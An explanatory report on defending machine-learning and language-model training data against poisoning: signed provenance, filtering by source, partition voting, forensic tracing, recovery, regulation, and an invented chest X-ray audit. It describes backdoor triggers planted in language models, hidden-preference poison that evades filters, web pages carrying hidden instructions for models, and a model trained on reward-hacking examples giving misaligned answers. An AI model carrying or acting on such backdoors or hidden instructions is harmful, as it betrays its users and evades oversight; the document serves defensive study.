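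They explain that in the 5,000 lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing numbers. The student cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. The extra lists have the same task without Michael or any trace of German, so the student links German to the name instead. The same thing happened with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grader mattered. The model gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as an untrained model. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure was 15.7%.

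Suppose an auditor trains a model on one supplier's dataset, finds no ill effects, and signs a statement saying so. The statement is true, but it doesn't cover what happens when a company mixes that dataset with data from other suppliers. The company would have to test the final mixture, and test it again if the proportions change.

### Signed sensors and adversarial inputs

Stokes and colleagues also propose signing the data that a finished model receives, as an optional last step. A car's camera could hold a private key and sign every frame, and the driving software would reject frames without a valid signature. If each signature also covered the time and a frame number, an attacker could not replay old footage.

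Signing images in the camera stops attackers who change them on the way to the model. Many published adversarial attacks adjust individual pixels, which an attacker on the road would usually have to do after the camera had taken the picture. Signing does not protect against changes to the scene itself, such as stickers on a stop sign. The camera takes an accurate picture of the altered stop sign and adds a valid signature, and the model makes the same mistake it would have made with an unsigned image.

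Other inputs have the same weakness. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the customer who submits the doctored loan application is the genuine applicant and could sign it. A website owner can sign a page that contains hidden instructions for language models. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested needs no input from the attacker, because the user's own request sets off the backdoor.

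### What provenance does for a defender

Supporters of provenance can accept all these failures and still recommend it, arguing that it reduces the number of people able to poison the data, makes those people traceable, and deters them.

Signed provenance does reduce the number of possible attackers. If users check signatures, an attacker has to act before the signing or obtain a key. If the company also accepts data only from contributors it knows, it shuts out strangers on the web, but it loses much of the text it wants and has to filter by source to keep the rest. The remaining attackers are mostly insiders and suppliers, who are fewer but often have better access than strangers.

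Tracing is perhaps the strongest part of the reply. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator recommend labelling each piece of data with its source, so that engineers can trace a problem to its cause and remove it. If DeepSeek kept such records, it could check whether Pliny's repository was in R1's training data. A company that finds one poisoned document could remove everything else from the same contributor. But tracing starts only when someone notices a problem. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have prompted anyone to investigate.

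Deterrence depends on who the attacker is. A labelling firm that signs its work could lose its contracts, and an employee whose name is on every edit risks dismissal or prosecution. Someone who posts comments from a throwaway account risks very little. Being identified is also less likely to deter an attacker who wants the credit, as Pliny did.

A developer can repair the original argument by replacing the assumption that the data were harmless with a weaker one, that they came from people who probably did not poison them and who checked them carefully. The conclusion is then only that the data are probably harmless, and how likely that is depends on what the developer knows about those people. A hospital's signature on records that its own doctors reviewed is therefore better evidence that the data are harmless than a signature on a billion crawled pages, even if both signatures use the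 same algorithm.

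## Screening data by source and recovering from a bad source

A content check tests the data themselves for signs of poisoning, usually one document at a time. With reliable source records, a developer can also assess all the documents from one website or contributor together. Staff won't notice one odd document among a billion, but they have reason to investigate several hundred similar ones from the same new account.

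Screening data by source works only if the source labels are right. An attacker who can put a trusted newspaper's name on poisoned text makes it look safer than it would with no label. Curators should therefore record the source when they collect each document and sign that record along with the content.

### Training with and without each source

In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed using source records to filter training data. Their method works as follows:

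1. The developer sets aside some examples known to be clean, called the trusted set.
2. A program groups the remaining data by source, such as the device or user account that supplied them.
3. For each group, it trains one model on all the remaining data and another on everything except that group.
4. It tests both models on the trusted set. If the model trained without the group does better, the program removes the group permanently and moves on to the next.

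Grouping records by source makes the harm easier to measure, because a hundred poisoned records change a model's accuracy more than one does. It also takes less time than an earlier method, which tested records individually and had to train a model at least once for each.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the idea on small classifiers trained on simulated sensor data. In one test, two of twelve devices sent only poisoned data, which made up 200 of the 1,000 training examples and lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to help. With 280, the model trained on the filtered data was nearly as accurate as one trained only on clean data.

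Further tests varied the number of examples per device and the share of devices the attacker controlled. These are some of the results. With two classes, guessing gives 50%.

| Examples per device | Compromised devices | Accuracy with no defence | With source filter | With clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
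| 70 | 70% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

The filter usually helped, but in the second row it did worse than no defence, probably because it removed honest devices. In a separate test with 100 examples per device, it stopped helping once the attacker controlled half the devices.

A second version needs no trusted set. It splits each source's data between training and testing, and excludes a source from both when evaluating it. In a simulation with one bad source, removing the poisoned data from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained examples with the source's false labels. Accuracy rose to 93% when those examples were removed too. The method needs source records to identify which test examples to leave out. Baracaldo and colleagues left a fuller evaluation of this version for later work.

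Both versions assume an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. An attacker planting a backdoor wants ordinary accuracy to stay the same, and the trusted set is unlikely to contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as the clean one on standard benchmarks, so this filter would have kept the poisoned data.

The filter can also remove an honest source whose material the trusted set does not cover, such as the only one with code in a rare programming language. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a different filter, warns that filtering can remove more from some sources than others, and that a removal does not prove a contributor acted maliciously. The method takes too much computation for large language models, since a thousand sources would require about a thousand training runs. It is more practical for small models.

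### Letting separately trained models vote

Another approach limits the damage from poisoned data without identifying it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into partitions, train one model on each, and use the models' most common answer as the output. A hash of each record determines its partition, so an attacker who adds a record cannot change which partitions the other records are in.

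Adding or removing a record changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Ignoring the rule for breaking ties, the number of such changes that an answer is guaranteed to survive is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 101 models judge a piece of code, and 64 call it insecure and 37 secure. The lead is 27, so the answer survives 13 changes. If an attacker turned 13 models, the vote would still be 51 to 50. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new one may land in another.

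According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which is harder.

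Source records allow the guarantee to be stated in terms of bad sources instead of bad documents. If one contributor supplies 250 poisoned documents and a program assigns documents to partitions by content, the poison could reach 250 partitions. Even a unanimous vote of 500 models is guaranteed to survive only 249 changed votes. If the program instead assigns documents by a hash of the contributor's name, all 250 go to the same partition and can change only one vote, so a lead of three votes is enough. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) calls this general approach source-based learning and compares it to putting each source's data in a separate sandbox.

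The developer can now tolerate a certain number of bad sources, however many documents each supplies. But an attacker who opens 250 accounts can again reach up to 250 partitions, so the method needs identities that are hard to obtain in bulk. It also works poorly for specialist knowledge, because if only one source covers a subject, only one model learns it and the others outvote that model.

Spreading poisoned documents across partitions may work better than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that one bad record can control a whole model. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 20 partitions, each partition gets about 12. The attack that Souly and colleagues tested failed even with 100 documents, so 12 would probably not plant the same backdoor in any of the models. The drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

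Protecting language models this way takes a lot of computation because many models have to vote on every token. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with one billion weights to choose software tools, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force the wrong tool. Training all 500 took less than two hours on one GPU. But a response that took 0.3 seconds from one model took 150 seconds when the same GPU ran all 500 in turn. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware.

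Ghitu and Wicker also tried 20 partitions against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the data. In the worst cases, its success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%. With that much poison, nearly every partition must have contained some, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply. The result is encouraging, but a stronger attack might succeed more often. The guarantees also cover only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor already in the base model would be present in every copy.

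*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a few partitions can give stronger guarantees than many when the individual models resist false labels well.

### Anomaly detection, deduplication and agreement between sites

Anomaly detectors flag records that look unlike the rest, but recent results on language-model data are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned mathematics questions and answers into 5,040 ordinary ones. After removing duplicates, the researchers ran three anomaly detectors, set to flag the most unusual 2%, and separately asked a language model to judge each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary answers.

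Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested poison that carries a hidden preference in harmless-looking text. None of their main filters flagged more than 6% of it, even when they told the filter how the attack worked. The filters caught a conventional backdoor with a conspicuous trigger, so they are still useful against crude attacks. The success of the hidden-preference attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. Limiting how much any one source can contribute should therefore help against the hidden-preference attack.

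Some filters compare new data with a set the developer believes to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites a test of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the clean set was poisoned. One did worse than guessing when a single image in 100 was poisoned. Filters that don't rely on a clean set tend to discard a lot of good data. Source records let the developer build the clean set from contributors who reviewed their own material, instead of from data that looks normal.

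Deduplication removes repeated text, which stops an attacker from gaining influence by posting the same document 250 times but not from putting the same trigger into 250 different documents. When a program finds repeated text, source records help staff interpret it. A software licence that appears on thousands of unrelated sites is ordinary, but the same odd instruction in hundreds of files from one account is suspicious.

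A developer can also require several independent sites to agree on a claim or an image label before accepting it. An attacker then has to control several sites instead of one. One person can buy many expired domains, so different web addresses don't prove that sites are independent. The developer also needs to know who owns the sites and whether they copy from each other. The developer should count the sites before removing duplicates, because removing them first would delete the evidence of agreement.

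Accepting only data that several sources agree on suits facts that many people write about. It would exclude most original writing and code, which appears in only one place, so a company could hardly build a large language model's training set this way. The company could still use agreement between sources to decide which documents staff should read first.

### Narrowing a search by hand

Suppose a dataset has 155 million documents, of which 250 contain poison. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of them is

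1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)ⁿ.

Staff who read 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1.86 million. At a minute per document, that would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

Now suppose staff use the source records to narrow their search to one contributor, who supplied 100,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones. One in 400 of these documents is poisoned, so reading about 1,200 of them, which takes about 20 hours, gives the same 95% chance of finding one. Staff can then remove the whole source without finding the other 249 by hand.

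Investigators first need a reason to suspect that source, such as a domain that changed owners shortly before the crawl or a sudden burst of uploads. If the attacker spread the documents over 250 accounts, the records would not shorten the search.

The calculation also assumes that a reader recognises poison on sight. That is reasonable for the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments but not for Hu and colleagues' poison, which looked like ordinary technical notes. Draganov and colleagues also thought their poisoned examples looked harmless, though they did not formally test human readers. If readers recognised only one poisoned document in ten, they would have to read about 12,000 documents from the suspect source, and if they recognised none, reading more would not help.

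### Tracing a failure to the data behind it

Once a model has visibly misbehaved, the developer has more to go on. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one input that a poisoned model got wrong. Their program needs the model and all its training data:

1. It estimates how each training record affects the model's weights and divides the records into two clusters with different effects.
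2. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one of the clusters.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster did not cause the failure, and the program sets it aside.
4. It divides the remaining records again and repeats the process until it cannot clear any more.

In tests on images and malware, 98.4% to 99.8% of the records the tracing program flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned records (its recall). Attempts to evade it reduced precision and recall by less than 4%. Each trace took between 2 and 209 minutes. To learn who supplied the flagged records, the developer also needs a log of where the data came from. High precision matters because a wrongly flagged record could lead to a false accusation.

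In several of these tests, 10% of the data was poisoned, which makes high precision easier to reach. On CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues report 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, that means wrongly flagging about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones. At the same false-positive rate, a search of 155 million documents would flag about 86,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

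Grouping the results by source could make such a search useful. A clean source of 100,000 documents would have about 55 false matches, while the source with the poison would have about 300. False matches may also cluster in honest sources that cover the same topic, so staff could use the counts to decide where to look, but not to prove who was responsible.

Newer methods trace a language model's behaviour back to its training examples, with mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares the model's internal representation of a bad answer with its representations of the training examples. It reports nearly 100% precision in finding backdoor examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000, of which 5% were poisoned. Gradient-based methods, which use the change to the weights that each example would cause, did poorly in the same test.

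Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made a gradient method fast enough to process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The method scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the models' harmful answers. It scored a random insecure example above a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are useful for deciding which examples to examine first, but they are far too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone.

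The answer also depends on how the developer describes the failure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) studies backdoors whose trigger works only in certain contexts, so a good tracing method must ignore harmless examples that contain the same trigger. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies tracing to backdoored code completions, the failure a company with a code-writing model would most want to investigate.

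In federated learning, many organisations or devices train a shared model without handing over their data, so nobody can search all the records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead traces a wrong answer to the participants who caused it.

### Comparing datasets with fingerprints

After finding a bad dataset, a developer needs to know which other datasets overlap with it. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype released in May 2025, estimates the overlap by comparing the datasets' fingerprints, without access to the original data. To make a fingerprint, it hashes every record in a dataset, applies 400 different hash functions to the results and keeps the smallest value from each function. The proportion of these values that match between two fingerprints estimates the number of records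 in both datasets as a fraction of all the distinct records in either.

The estimated overlap is expected to be within about five percentage points of the true value. On MNIST, Trail of Bits estimated a 52.5% overlap between the full training set and half of it, when the true overlap was 50%. Longer fingerprints give more accurate estimates but take more computation.

Datasig can show that two models probably learned from much the same data, but it does not detect poison. It is also too coarse to find one bad source in a large dataset. A source of 100,000 documents makes up 0.06% of a dataset of 155 million, so the fingerprints of the source and the dataset would usually have no values in common. Adding 250 poisoned documents would barely change the dataset's fingerprint, so the clean and poisoned versions would look the same. To find a bad source or detect a small addition, the developer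 needs full manifests or lists of record hashes.

### Recovering after poisoning

Suppose a customer reports that the company's code-writing model adds a security hole whenever a certain project name appears. A recovery could go as follows:

1. **Identify the source.** Staff save the logs, the failing prompt and the affected model before changing anything. They trace the failure to likely training records and look up who supplied them. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only database of data changes partly for this purpose. The named source may itself be a victim, such as a website whose domain an attacker bought.
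2. **Find everything that used it.** Staff search the manifests for every dataset version with records from that source, then the training records for every model that used those versions. The list has to include fine-tuned and quantised copies, and any model trained on text that an affected model wrote.
3. **Withdraw those versions.** The company removes them from its servers and adds their digests to customers' rejection lists.
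4. **Make a clean dataset.** The curators remove the source, check other accounts with the same owner, and sign the result as a new version.
5. **Repair the model.** The company retrains from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any data from the source, or tries to make the model forget them.
6. **Test, sign and notify.** Staff test the new model with the known trigger and variations of it, then sign the release. They tell users which digests to stop using, what the old model may have done, and which version replaces it. The bank may need to review code that the old model wrote.

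Retraining is often the most expensive step. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the company can return to the base model and repeat only that stage. If it entered the main training set, an early checkpoint may save very little. With 250 poisoned documents shuffled through a dataset, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of the run. A later checkpoint is useful only if the company added data in stages and has records showing when it first used the bad source.

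Unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records. It takes less computation than retraining, but the result is harder to trust. Shan and colleagues use an approximate form of unlearning to find poisoned data, which only requires comparing the model's confidence before and after. Repairing a model is harder because the repair has to remove the backdoor completely, and a model that no longer responds to the known trigger may still respond to another. Further training on clean data is not dependable either, since it weakened the backdoor only slowly in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Retraining is the safer choice for a model that writes a bank's software.

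A company can make it easier to remove a source's data later by planning for removal. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built language models with up to 37 billion weights in which each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model. Removing a module removes the influence of that owner's data without retraining. Shi and colleagues designed this so that owners could withdraw their data, and did not test it against poisoning. Removing a bad contributor's module would work in the same way, but would not remove poison from the shared public model, which every module depends on.

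## Judging whether a dataset or model is protected

A supplier that describes its data and models as "signed and encrypted" might check every file before every use, or it might have signed one file that nobody ever checks. A buyer, auditor or regulator can find out which by asking these questions in order.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the supplier sign? | A manifest with the hash of every data, label, weight and template file | "The model is signed", with no list of files |
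| When? | Timestamps from an independent service for the data on arrival and for the model after training and at release | One signature, added just before the sale |
| Who signed? | A named person or system whose certificate the buyer can trace | A valid signature from a key that nobody can match to a name |
| Who verifies? | Recent logs from the programs that load the data and the model | "Anyone can verify it" |
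| What happens if a check fails? | A demonstration in which the program refuses an altered file | A warning that staff may or may not read |
| Who holds the keys? | A list of who can sign and who can decrypt, with records of approvals | One administrator who can both edit the data and sign them |
| Which data are outside the scheme? | A list of unsigned material, with its source and size | "None", from a company that built on someone else's model |

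The order saves time, because a supplier who signed only the weights has nothing useful to say about who checks the dataset.

An auditor should test whether the system handles failed checks as claimed. On a spare copy, the auditor can change one label, delete a signature file, sign a model with an unapproved key, and swap in an older signed version. The program should refuse to continue each time. It is most likely to miss the older version, because its signature is still valid.

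For encryption, the auditor also needs to know whether the method detects changes and where the files exist unencrypted. If a hardware check controls release of the decryption key, the auditor should ask who reviewed the program that receives the key.

Suppliers can easily fail to mention data that the scheme doesn't cover. A company may have signed all 50,000 of its fine-tuning examples but started from a base model that another company trained on billions of web pages. Its signatures then cover only a tiny part of the data the model learned from.

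### The May 2025 joint guidance

The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is non-binding advice for organisations that use AI, particularly defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. They want the original data and each revision signed with quantum-resistant signatures, and the data encrypted in storage, in transit and during processing. A training program should check the database's certificate each time it opens the data. If the check fails, staff should stop the training and audit the whole database.

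The agencies acknowledge that filtering poison out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust. Read strictly, this advice would rule out almost every large language model, since nobody can properly check trillions of tokens.

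Some of the other advice looks weak against backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' later experiments. The agencies also treat a sudden change in performance as a more likely sign of attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor doesn't change performance until someone uses its trigger.

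### What a supplier's certificate is worth

The agencies advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from "known" compromised data. This wording gives suppliers a reason not to look for poison, because a supplier who has never looked can honestly sign, while a thorough search may find some that must be disclosed. It also makes the certificate hard to enforce, because a buyer who later finds poison would have to show that the supplier knew about it.

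Certifying a percentage of records as clean gives little assurance. If a supplier certifies that 99.99% of a million records are clean, up to 100 could still be poisoned. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024) cites a NIST warning that an attacker may need to control only a few dozen training samples.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies more usefully suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results. A supplier could plant 250 poisoned documents of several kinds in a copy of its data and report how many its filters found. The buyer would learn how well the filters catch those kinds of poison, though not others. The certificate should also give the date of the last search and commit the supplier to telling buyers about anything it finds later.

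### CoSAI's three maturity levels

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels, which a buyer can use to judge how much a supplier is able to prove.

At the first level, the organisation signs only the finished model. The signature can show who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not what went into them. Most signed models are probably at this level.

At the second level, the organisation links each signature to those on earlier models and other components. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model, the organisation can show which of its products descend from that model.

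At the third level, the organisation also signs detailed statements about how it made the model, how the model performed in tests and which rules the model meets. Programs enforce policies based on these statements, for example by rejecting any model without an outside auditor's signed test result. The organisation can show a buyer the policy and a log of rejected models.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A third-level company that builds on a first-level base model has a gap in its records. CoSAI expects such mixtures of levels and recommends systems that fall back on partial checks, so a buyer should ask which checks the supplier skipped.

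CoSAI goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a faulty model harms someone, the signature is good evidence that the model came from that producer, so it could support a liability claim.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets behind the product, ideally with the version, supplier and hash of each. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists one format, the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials, among ready-made tools. SPDX, another common format, is an international standard. If researchers find that a public dataset is poisoned, a hospital can search its suppliers' bills of materials to find which of its products used that dataset.

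An unsigned bill is a text file that anyone with access can edit. If a supplier trained on version 4 of a dataset and someone changes the bill to name the corrected version 5, the hospital has no way to detect the change. The bill also doesn't show who vouches for it, so in CoSAI's terms the hospital has no claimant to trust or hold responsible.

A signature fixes both problems, but the signer can still leave out a dataset or name it too vaguely. An entry such as "public chest X-rays" does not identify particular files. The hospital should ask for a digest of each component and compare the digests with the signed manifests.

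### Laws and standards in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the most direct legal rules on poisoning, which apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores loan applicants but not normally a model that helps a bank's programmers write code. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, data for these systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Providers have to manage matters such as the data's origin, labelling and biases.

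The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers cybersecurity, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 mentions signatures or encryption. A provider could use both techniques and still break Article 10, or could comply with Article 15 by other means.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A system already on the market by then generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a buyer could be using an exempt product for years. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have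 to comply by August 2030.

Under the same regulation, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products. That law mentions encryption as one way to protect confidential data.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the separate rules for general-purpose models. A technical standard could clarify what the Act requires. The proposed cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers data and model poisoning but was still a draft in June 2026.

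ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished European standard. Developers who follow it must publish hashes of the model components they share, though these help only users who get them from a trusted source. Developers must also record where they got public training data and how they used it. The record should include each page's address and the time of collection, so that developers can check later whether a reported attack reached their data. ETSI expects them to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon align its own code of practice with the standard.

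In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and describes goals rather than particular tools. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for federal systems, and agencies select from it according to risk. FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for the hardware and software that carry out encryption and signing.

| Document | Status | Signatures | Encryption | What it mainly requires |
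|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required | A result: suitable data, with documented management |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Not required | Not required | A result: security appropriate to the risk |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Not required, but hashes are | Not required by name; confidential data need "proportionate protections" | Specific steps and records |
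| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Not required | Not required | Results |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Used for US federal systems | One of the available controls | One of the available controls | Controls chosen by risk |
| FIPS 140-3 | Applies when US agencies use cryptography to protect sensitive data | Sets standards for the module | Sets standards for the module | Tested cryptographic modules |
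| May 2025 joint guidance | Advice | Recommended | Recommended | Nothing binding |

A supplier's signatures do not make it "compliant with the AI Act", because the Act does not define compliance in terms of signatures.

### An audit of a medical-imaging supplier

Suppose a hospital group is considering a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Larkfield Imaging, an invented company, trained it from scratch on 200,000 labelled images from four hospitals.

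Larkfield passes every signature check. Its manifest covers all the images and labels, an independent service timestamped the signature, and the training record contains the same Merkle root. Two employees must approve each release, and the signing key stays in a hardware module. Larkfield stores the files with authenticated encryption. When the auditor changes a label, deletes a signature, tries an unapproved key or substitutes an old version, the program does not run.

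The auditor then compares the training images with the hospital group's own X-rays:

| Type of X-ray | Share of Larkfield's images | Share of the hospital group's X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at the bedside with a portable machine | 3% | 35% |
| Patient under 16 | 0.5% | 12% |

Bedside X-rays usually show patients too ill to stand, and a collapsed lung can be harder to see when the patient is lying down. The model was trained on few X-rays of the patients for whom a missed collapse is most dangerous.

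To check the labels, the auditor first gets the full list of labels and image hashes and recomputes the signed root from it. The auditor chooses which images to inspect only after this step, so Larkfield cannot swap a badly labelled image for a better one. The auditor picks 400 images at random from the 10,000 labelled "collapsed" and 400 from the 190,000 labelled "normal". Two radiologists read them without seeing the labels, and a third settles disagreements.

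They find that 72 of the "collapsed" images (18%) show no collapse, and that 12 of the "normal" ones (3%) do. For the whole dataset, that suggests

collapses labelled correctly: 10,000 × 0.82 = 8,200

collapses labelled normal: 190,000 × 0.03 = 5,700.

The labels therefore miss about 5,700 of 13,900 collapsed lungs, or 41%. The sample contained only 12 such errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 55%, and even 27% is far too high. Yet Larkfield could truthfully advertise that about 96% of its labels are correct, because most of the images are normal. The errors came from a program that took the labels from doctors' written reports and read "unchanged" as "normal", even when the unchanged finding was a collapsed lung.

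Larkfield also reports that its model is 95% accurate, but it measured this on images labelled by the same program. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and Larkfield could still answer yes.

The auditor reports that the data are intact but unsuitable for this hospital group, and would probably fail Article 10 if it applied. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the high-risk rules will cover such devices from August 2028. However, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 may take medical devices out of those requirements (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, 2026). The hospital group should therefore put its own requirements for coverage and label quality in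 the contract.

Using the model only for adults who can stand would reduce the coverage problem but leave the false labels. Larkfield would still have to correct those labels, sign the corrected dataset as a new version and retrain the model. The auditor would then draw a new sample from that version and test the retrained model on confirmed cases from the hospital group's own patients.
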